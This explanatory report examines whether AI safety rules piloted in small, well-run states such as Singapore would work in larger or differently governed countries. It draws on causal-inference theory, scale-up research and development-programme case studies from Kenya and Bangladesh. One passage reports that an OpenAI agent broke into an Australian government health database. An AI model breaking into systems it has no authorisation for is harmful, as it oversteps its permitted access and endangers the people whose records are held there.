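# Do AI safety rules tested in small countries work in large ones?

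## The case for testing AI rules in small countries

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, tests and institutions that governments use to try to keep AI safe to build and use. Most of it is only a few years old, so governments drafting their first rules have little evidence about which ones work. A few small countries, especially Singapore, have offered to help by trying measures early and sharing what they learn.

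Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed this approach internationally on 28 October 2026, when he called for willing countries to run a joint pilot of AI incident reporting. He was speaking at a video meeting on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a few companies build. Norway and Finland hosted the meeting, and 22 countries and the European Commission took part, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Wong's model was aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents to raise safety standards. He pointed out that what is currently known about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, while the governments and businesses that use the models encounter failures of their own. Some of those failures do no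 harm and existing rules don't require anyone to report them, but other organisations could still learn from them.

Participants would first agree on incident categories and the details to record, then look for secure ways to collect and exchange the reports. Working at this scale would let them "test what works, identify the practical difficulties, and build confidence" before anyone considered a wider framework. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reported that Wong wanted participation to be voluntary and the exchange to respect security and commercial sensitivities. Finland and Norway promised talks among experts afterwards, but set no timetable and did not say that the pilot would go ahead.

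On 21 September, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. Leaders and foreign ministers of 20 countries signed it at the launch, along with the president of the European Commission. Half of those countries have fewer than ten million people. Neither the United States nor China, home to the leading developers, was among them. About 30 countries had signed by 2 November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). A week later, governments and some of the largest AI companies met in Paris and pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, as Teige (2026) reported in *Finland’s AI Safety Push*.

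Few people would dispute the first half of Wong's reasoning, that a trial run among willing countries should expose practical faults, such as overlapping categories or forms that nobody fills in, more easily than a treaty would. The step from the trial to the wider framework is harder to justify because it assumes that what works for the volunteers will also work for countries that did not volunteer. Small states make a similar assumption when they offer to share what they have learnt at home, namely that success in a small, well-administered place predicts success in a larger or differently governed one.

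In this report, a small jurisdiction is a state or self-governing territory of up to about ten million people. Singapore, with a little over six million, qualifies, as do Denmark, Estonia and New Zealand, but the Netherlands, with about 18 million, does not. A pilot is a measure that one or more governments try in a limited place, time or group to learn whether to extend it. The implementer is the body that carries out a measure, such as a ministry, regulator or charity. Its administrative capacity is the staff, skill, money and authority it has for the job.

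### Why small states attract pilots

The practical argument is that a pilot one ministry can approve in a small country may need negotiation between several in a large one. In *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy*, a study for the Dutch foreign ministry, Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes (2026) count three major bodies in Singapore's AI governance: the Ministry of Digital Development and Information and two organisations under it, the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the Smart Nation initiative. One ministry therefore oversees both the people who build the testing tools and the people who draft the national strategy. In France, which has more than ten times the population, three ministries share responsibility for carrying out the national AI strategy, and the AI testing institute the government set up in 2025 mainly coordinates existing agencies.

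Singapore can also revise its measures quickly, because most of them are not law. In *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?*, in *Issues in Science and Technology* (2025), Manoj Harjani writes that Singapore has no legislation specific to AI. It relies on general statutes and voluntary guidance, including a model governance framework (2019), a testing toolkit called AI Verify (2022) and a companion framework for generative AI (2024). An agency can rewrite this guidance without going to parliament. Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister, called the approach "nimble" in 2025. The rationale, according to the Tech for Good Institute's *Assurance as Infrastructure*, is that regulators find out what works in practice before they decide what to make compulsory. Firms can design to requirements they can test instead of guessing what a law will mean.

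The results of a pilot have to persuade outsiders, so trust and neutrality matter. Pong Soon Wu, in RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), describes small states as honest brokers in AI governance. Singapore hosts large American and Chinese technology firms and keeps on good terms with both sides, while Estonia's record in digital government makes its views on security and public services more credible. Richardson and Plueckebaum (2026), in *Pacing AI development is possible. How can Singapore contribute to this?*, apply the idea to frontier AI. They argue that countries could agree to slow development, but only with verification mechanisms that all sides trust, and that Singapore is in a unique position to contribute to these. The caption to their article calls the country a "convenor and testbed".

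Singapore's ministers have argued all year for testing AI rules in small countries. In July Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, told a meeting of governments in Geneva what Singapore had learnt about governing AI (Teo, 2026, *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo’s Intervention at the Global Dialogue*). On another occasion she said she hoped that "soft" standards worked out with industry in Singapore would become the basis for formal ones (IAPP, *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives*). Her colleague Tan Kiat How argued in September that countries with different regulatory approaches could still agree on evaluation and incident reporting (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Days later the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called at the United Nations for common rules and testing standards (CNA,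 2026, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*).

Outside Singapore, some writers on middle powers (countries with regional influence that are not great powers) expect good rules to spread by imitation. One government tries a rule, and others copy it if they like the results. Political scientists call this policy diffusion.

Small states also have something to gain from testing AI rules. In May, Wong told a forum of business and political leaders from Singapore and New Zealand that their two small, open economies were unlikely to build the largest models but could lead in using AI, according to The Star's *New Zealand and Singapore can collaborate more on AI* (2026). Such a country gains influence if others adopt its standards, and in *Singapore AI*, Forbes, Brimble and Bin Zaid (2026) see Singapore's recent governance and safety initiatives as a sign of its ambition to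 shape global norms. This doesn't make the results of its pilots wrong, but most of the people who vouch for Singapore as a test site work for its government or write for its institutions and newspapers, so they have more reason to publicise a success than a failure.

### What a success would be evidence of

The first doubt about the argument is that the features that make a pilot easy to run may also be what made it succeed. A voluntary scheme for testing AI products, for example, might start quickly because one ministry controls it, attract firms because they deal with that ministry all the time and want its goodwill, and lead to repairs because the ministry employs engineers who understand the results. The same written rules might achieve nothing in a large federation where most firms have never met the national regulator and the regulator has no engineers to spare. It is impossible to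 tell from the pilot how much each feature contributed, because nobody ran the scheme with any of them missing.

*Governing intelligence*, a scholarly article on Singapore's AI framework, describes the country as an early user of new technology, "pro-business" and "tech optimistic", with a strong tradition of regulating for public safety. This combination is uncommon. Whether Singapore's approach could, in the article's words, "be adopted elsewhere with the same effect" depends on how much the combination contributed to that effect.

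Small pilots are still useful despite this doubt. If a reporting form baffles experienced officials in Singapore, it will probably baffle officials in most other places, and the designers have learned this from a small trial. Failure under favourable conditions is a fairly strong warning to everybody else, and it is stronger evidence than success under the same conditions, which is what the promoters of a pilot want to export.

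The case for testing rules in small countries also depends on what counts as a successful export. A measure is adopted when another jurisdiction enacts or copies it, whatever follows. Its effect transfers only if it produces a similar result in the new place. Suppose a country of five million people requires its hospitals to report serious errors by diagnostic software. In the first year the hospitals send in 300 reports, a team of six reads them and spots a recurring fault, and the manufacturer fixes it. A country of 100 million then copies the law word for word. Adoption is complete when the law takes effect. But at the same rate of reporting, the health ministry will receive 6,000 reports a year. If it has two people to read them, the next fault may go unnoticed, in which case patients are no safer than before and the effect has not transferred.

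Several of the advantages claimed for small states mainly help their rules get adopted elsewhere. A neutral country with a good reputation will find it easier to get its rules copied, and imitation spreads them further. Neither reputation nor imitation gives the copying government much reason to think that the rule will work at home. A good reputation may even do harm if it leads officials to copy a rule without asking whether it will.

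The Dutch study is an example of interest in policies before there is much evidence about them. Heijmans and colleagues looked at Britain, Denmark, France and Singapore for practices that the Netherlands might borrow, and called Singapore's strategy "a compelling model for similar nations". They also warned that many of the initiatives in all four countries were too new to evaluate properly, and advised the Dutch government to base its approach first on its own interests. That advice is sensible, but it leaves a ministry with a list of attractive policies and no estimate of their effects.

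### Small is not the same as well run

Good administration is not a by-product of small size, though it can look like one because Singapore, Denmark and Estonia appear so often in discussions of digital government. The World Bank's indicator of government effectiveness combines surveys and expert ratings of public services, the civil service, and how governments make and carry out policy. Singapore has for years ranked at or very near the top of some 200 countries and territories. Denmark comes close behind, and Estonia is lower but still in the top quarter. Other small states rank close to the bottom, including the Central African Republic, Guinea-Bissau and Comoros, which all have well under ten million people.

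The indicator records perceptions, and a country can have an excellent civil service with no officials who know how to evaluate an AI model. Singapore came 11th on a narrower ranking of responsible AI governance, the Global Index on Responsible AI, as IAPP reported. Even so, Singapore's administration is at one extreme of the world's range, which matters when it reports that a measure worked. Another country can differ from Singapore in population, administrative capacity or both. A large, well-run country has to worry mostly about the difference in population. A small, poor state may be close to Singapore in size and still be a worse candidate for its rules than Germany.

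Malaysia, which neighbors Singapore, has more than 30 million people. Gobind Singh Deo, a Malaysian minister, has argued that regulations remain on paper where no dedicated agency enforces them, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

### Three groups of AI measures

AI governance measures differ in how much they depend on the administration that carries them out. They fall roughly into methods for testing models, duties on organisations that use AI, and powers over the companies that develop it.

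A testing method is a procedure, often using software, for finding out how an AI system behaves. AI Verify, for example, sets out 11 principles, including transparency, safety and fairness, and provides technical tests for fairness, explainability and robustness. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation also maintains Project Moonshot, an open-source kit for testing language models, with tools for "red teaming", in which testers try to make a system fail. Testing methods look like the easiest measures to transfer to other countries, because the software runs on a computer in Nairobi much as it does in Singapore. Somebody in Nairobi still has to choose tests that suit local languages and uses, and act on the results.

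Duties on users apply to the hospital, bank or ministry that uses an AI system. A government might require it to check the system's output, keep a person in charge of certain decisions, or report failures. Because the user is in the government's own territory, even a small state can enforce these duties if it has the inspectors. In Singapore, according to the Tech for Good Institute, a regulated firm whose essential service depends on cloud or outsourced infrastructure stays accountable wherever its supplier hosts the service. Wong's pilot would draw on the experience of the same users, but would not compel them to report. The results of such duties seem likely to vary most with administrative capacity, because the duties depend on officials to inspect users and read their reports.

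Powers over developers include demanding information about a model, testing it before release, and delaying or forbidding the release. Even a well-run small state is limited in how far it can use these powers. The Tech for Good Institute concedes that a small, open economy cannot change how companies build frontier models through its own statutes alone. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) expressed concern about countries that come to rely on systems they neither control nor can fully inspect.

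*S'pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (Chee, 2026) reports that in October 2026, after an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian health database, Singapore and other countries asked the major AI companies for full and immediate transparency. K. Shanmugam, a senior minister in Singapore, said governments needed details from the firms in real time. This was a request, so other governments can learn little from the companies' answers about how those companies would respond to an order.

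## Theory: when a result carries from one place to another

Whether Singapore's results would hold elsewhere is a question of external validity, the term researchers in medicine and social policy use for how far a result found in one setting holds in others. The problem is easiest to see in a randomised controlled trial, the most rigorous kind of pilot, because any remaining doubt has little to do with careless measurement.

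Suppose a small country is considering requiring every firm that sells AI products to hire an outside auditor once a year. It first imposes this audit duty on half of the firms, chosen by lot. A year later, it compares the share of firms in each group that comply with the national safety rules. Because only chance decided which firms had the duty, the two groups should be similar in other respects, so the duty probably caused any large gap in compliance. The gap, in percentage points, is the effect size. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright warn in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018) that drawing lots does not make the groups equal in everything else or guarantee a precise estimate. In a trial with forty firms, most of the well-run ones may end up in the same group by chance.

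People tend to conclude too much from trials, even large ones. Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, distinguishes three claims: that a policy works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A good trial can establish that the policy works somewhere, but a government considering it needs to know that it will work at home. Cartwright complains that advocates of trials switch between the claims, sometimes within a single sentence. In *Evidence, Argument and Prediction* (2013), she contrasts what worked "there, then" with what will work "here, now, as we would implement it".

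On Cartwright's account, a trial result is evidence that a measure will work elsewhere only as part of an argument whose other premises are also true, and she wants people to state those premises so that others can check them. Her paper *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013) names two: the measure can play the same causal role in both places, and everything it needs to work is present for at least some people in the new place. This standard is demanding. Governments often have to act on incomplete arguments, and Cartwright accepts that the checking must stop somewhere. But a rigorous trial does not strengthen a weak assumption elsewhere in the argument.

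### Support factors

A support factor is a local condition without which a measure does not produce its effect. Cartwright shows where these conditions enter a trial with a simple equation for each participant:

Y = a + bX + W

In the audit example, Y is how well a firm complies, and X is 1 if the firm has the duty and 0 if it does not. The firm's starting point is a, the difference the duty makes to that firm is b, and the contribution of everything unrelated to the duty is W. The trial estimates the average of b over all the firms in it.

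The value of b depends on the support factors as well as on the duty itself. An audit might need an auditor who understands the product, somebody at the firm who can act on the findings, and a regulator who would notice if nobody did. With all of these present, b may be large, but it may be zero if one is missing. It could be negative for a firm whose only engineer spends a month preparing for the auditor instead of fixing faults. The trial result averages b over all these cases. That average will be the same in another country only if each combination of support factors is as common there as in the trial, or if the differences happen to cancel out. Cartwright expects the mix to differ in most cases.

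Her main example is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. It covered rural areas with about nine million people and combined extra food for children with health care and lessons for mothers. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited this and other nutrition programmes with half to three quarters of the fall. Bangladesh then modelled a project on it. Save the Children UK reported that after six years malnutrition was as common in the project's areas as outside them, although carers in the project's areas had learnt more about feeding children.

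The usual explanation is that the same components played different roles in the two places. Many Bangladeshi families fed the child the project's food instead of the normal meal and gave the child's usual share to someone else. The project taught mothers, but in rural Bangladesh men did the shopping, and in many households the mother-in-law managed domestic matters. A planner who had listed the support factors as "mothers" and "food" would have found both in Bangladesh. A more abstract principle could have held in both places, something like "teach whoever decides what the child eats, and make sure that the child eats more".

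The same mistake is possible with AI rules. Audits in the pilot country may work because the auditor reports to the compliance officer, and compliance officers there can stop a product launch. In a country where only the founder can do that, an exact copy of the rule would send the report to the wrong person, and a reworded version might work better. Hortal's *Evidence-based policies, nudge theory and Nancy Cartwright* describes Cartwright's remedy as two searches, a "horizontal" one for support factors and a "vertical" one for the causal principle at the right level of abstraction.

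A measure can also have a side effect in some places that works against its purpose. Cartwright discusses British social workers who press fathers to attend parenting classes. The classes may teach a father to look after his child better, but where attending is a public humiliation, they might also make him angry and so harm the child. Mandatory incident reports could backfire similarly where prosecutors use them against the people who file them.

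Cartwright insists that results sometimes carry over to very different places, because things that look quite different can play the same role, and that a government can err by rejecting a measure that would have worked. The adopting country doesn't have to reproduce the pilot's mix of support factors, and would do better to aim for a good mix, for instance by training people to act on audits before it requires any. But it can't safely adopt a measure without asking whether its own support factors are adequate. Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid mothers to attend clinics and keep their children in school, inspired similar programmes in some thirty countries. Its founder, Santiago Levy, has said that many places that want such a programme are bound to fail, in some cases because the clinics do not exist.

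### Reweighting a result for a new country

Support factors help a government decide what to look for, but it can't use them to calculate how large a rule's effect will be in a new place. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) work out when that calculation is possible. They observe that researchers like to list threats to external validity, which makes them look prudent, but seldom state the assumptions that would allow a result to carry over, because these attract criticism. Their paper states such assumptions, which they call licences to transport.

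In their simplest example, a trial in Los Angeles has measured the effect of a treatment in each age group, and somebody wants to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, there is no need for a second trial. One can take the Los Angeles result for each age group and weight it by that group's share of New York's population:

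P∗(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P∗(z)

Here y is the outcome, z is the type of person (in this case, the age group) and the star marks the new place. The expression do(x) means that somebody imposed the treatment x, as opposed to merely observing who chose it. The sign Σ is an instruction to add up over all the types. Applying the formula once with the measure and once without it, and subtracting, gives the version that a ministry would use:

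effect in the new place = sum over types of (pilot's effect for that type × new place's share of that type)

Suppose the audit duty raises compliance by 40 percentage points in firms that have compliance staff and by 5 points in firms that do not. In the small country that ran the pilot, 80% of firms have such staff, so the average effect is

0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 5 = 33 points.

In a second country only 30% of firms have them. It should expect

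0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 5 = 15.5 points.

A government that copied the duty because of the headline figure would get less than half of what it hoped for, even though the duty and each type of firm's response to it were the same as in the pilot.

The second country can do this calculation only if the pilot's organisers publish results by type of firm, and even then the figure it relies on most may be the least reliable. If 100 firms took part, only 20 of them lacked compliance staff, perhaps ten with the duty and ten without. A different result at just one of these firms would move the estimate of 5 points by 10 points. This is a minor problem for the pilot country, where such firms are a fifth of the total, but a serious one for a country where they are 70%.

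### When reweighting fails

The formula assumes that firms of the same type respond in the same way in both countries, so the choice of types matters. Pearl and Bareinboim show how this choice can go wrong with a version of their example in which the researchers recorded language skill instead of age. Skill tends to go with age but does not affect the treatment or the outcome. The researchers find that sk 
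ills differ between New York and Los Angeles. If the two cities have the same ages and New Yorkers learn languages earlier in life, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting it would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, and skill goes with age in the same way in both cities, the result needs some adjustment. The data on skills and outcomes can be identical in both cases, so the researchers have to know why the populations differ to tell which case applies.

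Compliance staff might be a similar stand-in. Firms in the pilot country may hire them because the firms are large and take the rules seriously. Suppose a third country's law requires every firm to name a compliance officer, and 90% have done so. The formula predicts an effect of 36.5 points, larger than in the pilot. But if most of these officers do little compliance work, the true effect could be close to 5 points.

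If the duty itself leads firms to hire compliance staff, the share of staffed firms will change once the duty takes effect. The simple formula then gives the wrong answer if the organisers sorted firms into types after the duty began, so they need to record each firm's type before the pilot starts.

Differences in how often regulators inspect firms are a more serious problem. In the second country, where 30% of firms have compliance staff, the regulator might be able to inspect firms only half as often as the pilot's regulator did. The figures of 40 and 5 points came from firms that expected inspections at the pilot's rate. If firms with compliance staff fixed what the auditors found mainly because an inspector might check, the effect among them could fall from 40 points to 20, and the effect among other firms from 5 to 2. The national effect would then be 7.4 points. If staffed firms fixed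 faults out of professional habit, the national effect would stay at 15.5 points. If firms ignore rules altogether once inspections become rare enough, it could be close to zero.

More careful weighting can't settle which of these will happen. Reweighting corrects for a different mix of firms, but here the effect within each type has changed, so 40 and 5 are the wrong numbers to weight. The pilot can't provide the right ones, because every firm in it faced the same inspection rate. In Pearl and Bareinboim's terms, the country can justifiably transport the result only if it can find a set of types within which the effect is the same as in the pilot.

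The organisers could have tested how much the result depends on inspections by inspecting some firms, again chosen by lot, half as often and reporting their results separately. They could not have varied the courts or the regulator's reputation in this way, because these are the same for every firm in a country. To learn how much the result depends on such conditions, they would have to run the pilot in several countries with different administrations.

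### The winner's curse

The pilot's 33 points, treated so far as the truth about the pilot country, are only an estimate, and governments tend to hear about a foreign pilot because its estimate was high. In an auction for something worth the same to every bidder, such as an oilfield, the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated its value, which economists call the winner's curse. Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019), in *The Science of Using Science*, point out that the same thing happens when researchers compete to find effective programmes. Although their errors may average out to zero across all the studies, the most impressive result tends to be an overestimate, and this bias grows with the number of competitors.

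The bias can be large. Suppose twenty countries each pilot a different AI measure, and every measure truly raises compliance by 10 points. Each pilot's estimate has a standard error of 12 points, meaning it is typically off by about that much. The highest of the twenty estimates will average about 32 points, even though no measure is better than any other. With five countries, it would average about 24.

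A government can correct for this if it has some idea of how well such measures usually work. Suppose that, before it saw the pilot, it thought the effects of similar duties averaged 10 points with a standard deviation of 10, so that about two thirds of them lay between 0 and 20. The pilot then shows 33 points with a standard error of 12. The best estimate lies between 10 and 33, and how far it moves towards the pilot's figure depends on how precise the pilot was:

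weight on the pilot = 10² ÷ (10² + 12²) = 100 ÷ 244 ≈ 0.41

best estimate = 10 + 0.41 × (33 − 10) ≈ 19 points

That is the best estimate for the country that ran the pilot. If the correction lowers the effect by the same proportion for both types of firm, the expected effect in the country where 30% of firms have compliance staff falls from 15.5 points to about 9.

The weakest part of this calculation is the prior, which is what the government believed before it saw the pilot. Few AI rules have a long enough record to base a prior on, so officials have to rely on evidence from older kinds of regulation or on their own judgement. If they thought that true effects varied twice as much, with a standard deviation of 20, their best estimate for the pilot country would be 27 points. Enthusiasts and sceptics can therefore reasonably disagree about the same pilot, though neither should treat the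 33 as the true effect.

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues also treat a finding as either true or false, and calculate how likely a statistically significant one is to be true. Suppose that only ten of 100 measures work, and that each is tested in a small trial with a 50% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. About five measures that work and four or five that don't will pass, so only about half of the successes are real. If a success is repeated in a second, independent trial, the chance that it is real rises to about 92%, and a second successful repeat raises it to 99%. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues suggest that governments wait until this probability reaches at least 95%, which in this example takes two successful repeats.

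Repeating a trial in the same country helps an adopting government rule out a chance result, but it doesn't show whether the government's own country lacks the support factors the rule depends on. To learn that, the government needs the trial repeated in a country more like its own.

### Why effects shrink at scale

A measure can also become less effective when it moves from a pilot to general use, even within one country. Researchers who study how programmes spread call this scale-up decay "voltage drop". Al-Ubaydli, Lee and colleagues (2020) note in *How can experiments play a greater role in public policy?* that critics of policy experiments emphasise it because many programmes that tested well have disappointed at scale.

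In 2019, the economists Omar Al-Ubaydli and John List and the surgeon Dana Suskind modelled a programme's net benefit (its benefits minus its costs) and identified six reasons it may change with scale. The examples on the right apply these reasons to the audit duty.

| Source of the change | Acts on | Possible form with an audit duty |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that participants have on one another, and the quality of administration | Benefit | The pilot's expert auditors give way to people with a checklist |
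| Participants who respond more than the average firm | Benefit | Firms that expect to gain from an audit volunteer first |
| Error in the pilot's estimate | Benefit | Ministries copy the pilot with the luckiest result |
| Recruitment and compliance costs that change with scale | Cost | Word of mouth brings in 50 firms, but 50,000 need reminders and fines |
| Participants who cost less to recruit than the average firm | Cost | Volunteers answer letters promptly |
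| Running costs that change with scale | Cost | Auditors' fees rise once every firm needs one |

People who expect to benefit most from a voluntary scheme are the easiest to recruit, so a pilot full of them will overstate the effect on everybody else. A similar error, called site selection bias, arises when organisers hold pilots in places where success is more likely. Economists have measured this bias in American energy-saving programmes.

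*What Can We Learn From Experiments?*, a shorter paper by the same three researchers, focuses more on the people who run a programme. Scientists testing their own idea have a strong incentive to follow the protocol, and can recruit able graduate students who will work for a good reference. At scale, a ministry or a large charity takes over, with ordinary staff and other priorities. Small community organisations that took on one American programme to prevent teenage pregnancy lacked regular classrooms, could not hire health educators and did not complete all eight sessions. Changing who runs a programme can matter even if its written design stays the same, and a trial in Kenyan schools tested this directly.

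Sometimes the new place barely implements the measure. After a promising trial of smaller classes, Tennessee gave its poorest school districts money to reduce their class sizes. The average class size in those districts fell from 26 to 25, and test scores did not improve. This is weak evidence about whether small classes work, because the districts never really had them, but an official who looked only at the budget might have concluded that the state had adopted the policy.

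Some obstacles, such as organised opposition, hardly appear until a measure is large. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues note that a small experiment can easily get around officials and businesses that stand to lose from a new idea, because it threatens them so little. An audit trial with 50 firms is unlikely to provoke a lobbying campaign, but a law that covers 50,000 gives an industry association reason to fight over its definitions. If the association wins exemptions for the riskiest products, the law will impose a different duty from the one tested in the trial.

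A shortage of skilled staff can also keep a result from carrying over to a larger place. When California cut class sizes across the whole state, it had to hire from a much larger pool of teachers than before. More of them had neither experience nor full certification, which reduced the benefit of the smaller classes, particularly in schools with many poor and minority pupils. A pilot may find the twenty good people it needs to evaluate an AI model. A large country that needs 2,000 will have to pay far more for them, lower its standards or wait while it trains them. If it pays more, it will take some of them from the firms it regulates.

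A permanent duty might also persuade some firms to register in a neighbouring country and sell from there, which a six-month trial gives them no reason to do. Compliance among the remaining firms could then rise simply because the worst ones had left, while customers kept using the same unsafe products. A large country may do better than the pilot in this respect because firms are reluctant to give up a big market, whereas a small country has little leverage over the developers of frontier models.

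### When effects grow with scale

Economists disagree about how common decay is. Larry Summers has said that large programmes will almost certainly have lower rates of return than the small ones that inspired them. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues disagree, at least on theoretical grounds. Several of the six sources in their model can raise or lower returns, and they think pessimists may have looked at too small a part of the problem.

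Costs can fall with scale. As American states built up their own training and coaching for a programme to improve behaviour in schools, the cost per school fell. Governments can also make participation compulsory, which saves the expense of persuading people to take part. A rule requiring audits might save money in both ways if auditors could reuse the same tests on thousands of products.

A pilot can also understate a measure's benefit if the measure helps people outside the pilot. In one trial of a pre-school programme, children in the comparison group gained more than half a standard deviation in cognitive test scores because their neighbours had taken part, so the gap between the groups was smaller than the programme's effect. In the same way, if firms outside an audit trial hear about a fault that an auditor found and fix it in their own products, the organisers will underestimate the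 benefit of the audit duty.

The case for growth is strongest for measures that become more useful to each participant as others join, as telephones did. Shared standards for incident reports are one example. Suppose that a fault in a widely used AI model causes one reportable failure every two years in each country, and that analysts need three similar reports to recognise a pattern. A country on its own would wait about six years. Twenty countries that pooled their reports would receive ten a year, so their analysts would have three in about four months. The countries would have to use the same categories, though, because analysts are unlikely to connect a failure filed as a software error in one country with one filed as a staff mistake in another.

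Not every standard gains in this way. A voluntary safety label may attract firms to a pilot because it sets them apart from their competitors, and that benefit disappears once every firm has the label. A government therefore has to ask why participants benefited. A failed pilot in a well-run country is usually a warning to others, but it is a weaker warning when the measure depends on large numbers, because the small scale itself makes success less likely. If five countries pooled their incident reports for a year and found no patterns, that would be weak evidence about what fifty would find.

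## Trials repeated at scale or by a different implementer

The most direct way to find out whether a result carries over is to repeat the trial with a change, such as a different implementer, number of participants or country. Researchers have rarely done this for regulation, but they have done it for schooling, health and anti-poverty programmes, mostly in poorer countries. Three of these programmes have a long enough history to follow from the first successful trial to the later ones.

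### Kenya's contract teachers

In 2009 the Kenyan government announced that it would pay primary schools to hire teachers on fixed-term contracts. Contract teachers earned much less than civil servants and were supposed to work harder because schools could replace those who taught badly. A charity had already raised test scores with such teachers in western Kenya.

Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, tested whether the government could do the same. They selected 192 government schools with large classes from all eight provinces and randomly assigned 64 to get no extra teacher, 64 to get one through the Ministry of Education, and 64 to get one through World Vision Kenya, the local affiliate of an international charity. The ministry and the charity used the same contracts, timetable and instructions to schools, and worked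 in the same country under the same laws, so the implementer was almost the only difference between the two programs.

After 17 months, pupils in the charity's schools scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than pupils in schools with no extra teacher. That would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. In the ministry's schools, the gain was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

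These figures depend on a statistical adjustment. In 2009, before the draw, pupils in the schools that went to the ministry already scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher than pupils in the charity's schools. Without adjusting for that difference, the gains are 0.15 for the charity and 0.12 for the ministry, and the gap almost disappears. Bold and colleagues think the imbalance arose by chance, since they drew coloured balls from bags and nobody outside the team had seen the scores. If so, the adjustment is right. But even the adjusted gap, 0.16, has a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 0.35. There is good reason to think the implementer mattered, but we can't tell from this trial how much.

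Recruitment doesn't seem to explain the gap. The ministry's schools were as likely as the charity's to find a teacher, and the ministry's recruits had more education. Two thirds of the ministry's recruits were friends or relatives of existing teachers or school management committee members, compared with 37% of the charity's. This looks like favouritism, but pupils of well-connected teachers learned no less than other pupils.

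The ministry was worse at routine administration. It paid its teachers three months late on average, while the charity paid its teachers two months late. About 85% of the ministry's teachers worked in schools that had received a monitoring visit, compared with 96% of the charity's. Late pay was associated with smaller gains in test scores, and an extra month's delay would account for about a third of the gap.

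Politics probably did more damage. In October 2010, four months after the trial's teachers started work, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, nearly one for every school. The national teachers' union sued, demanded permanent jobs for them and went on strike, and in September 2011 the government gave in. The dispute did not formally cover the trial's teachers, but 38% of those who worked for the ministry believed that the union represented their interests, against 15% of those who worked for the charity. A teacher who expects a permanent job anyway has less reason to impress the school.

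Among the ministry's teachers, those who had contact with the union or worked alongside one of the 18,000 produced gains 0.25 to 0.3 standard deviations smaller than the rest. The charity's teachers showed no such pattern. Bold and colleagues attribute roughly half of the gap to the backlash. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because contact with the union was not randomized.

The government had meant to use the trial to design its national programme, but political pressure from outside the ministry led it to hire the 18,000 teachers before there were any results. Waiting would have been useful, because the researchers had also varied the teachers' pay, who hired them, and whether the school's management committee was trained to supervise them. The ministry's best version, which combined higher pay, a trained committee and central hiring, raised scores by 0.53 standard deviations.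 The charity's best version, which had the same pay and training but let the school do the hiring, raised them by 0.81. Only four schools tried each of these versions, so the estimates are unreliable. Still, the national programme left out the training, and the most similar version in the trial did not help pupils at all. The researchers had no data on how much the 18,000 teachers' pupils learned.

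Under the charity, contract teachers did roughly as well across eight provinces as they had in western Kenya, after adjusting for how long they had taught the pupils. The result therefore held in new places but not under a new implementer. If this pattern is common, a government looking for foreign rules to copy should worry more about whether the other country's regulator resembles its own than about whether the country itself is similar.

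### Bangladesh's migration loans

In northern Bangladesh, farm work is scarce every autumn before the harvest, and poor households skip meals. Many send a man to work elsewhere for a few months, but others can't afford the journey. In 2008 researchers offered some of these households about $9, enough for a return bus ticket and a few days' food, on condition that somebody migrated. The share of households that sent a migrant rose from 36% to 58%, according to VoxDev's *The path to scale* (2017), and families who received the offer ate substantially more. A second trial in 2014 covered 5,764 households, and the offer raised migration by 40 percentage points in villages where most eligible households received it.

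The charity Evidence Action expanded the scheme under the name No Lean Season. At the end of 2017 GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, named it one of its nine top charities. A local microfinance lender ran the scheme for about 158,000 eligible households in 2017 and 144,000 in 2018, and researchers again chose the villages at random.

*Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) reports that the loans raised migration in the two pilot districts by 4 points in 2017, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by 12 points in 2018. In six other districts of the same region, they had no detectable effect in 2018. An earlier draft, *External Validity and Implementation at Scale* (2022), put the average effect across old and new districts at 6 points.

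Mitchell and colleagues blame the loan officers' incentives. Take 100 eligible households, of which 36 will send a migrant anyway, 22 will do so only with a loan, and 42 will stay at home regardless. The 22 gain most from the scheme, but nobody can identify them by looking. An officer who has 40 loans to hand out, and whose job depends on handing them out, will start with people who migrated last year, because they are the most likely to accept. If all 36 regular migrants take a loan, only four loans remain, so the officer meets the target but the scheme changes the plans of four households at most.

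The officers did face incentives of this kind. In 2017, 85% of them had a target for the number of loans, and lending almost stopped when the total reached the planned 40,000. According to The Economist's *More is less*, many organisers seem to have had to sign up 450 migrants each. The lender dropped the targets in 2018, but officers who made few loans were still unlikely to keep their jobs. Only about half of the eligible households surveyed that year remembered an offer, and these tended to be households that had sent migrants before. The researchers estimate that officers put nearly twice as much effort into regular migrants who would take a loan as into households that needed one to migrate. This estimate is rough because it relies on what households remembered.

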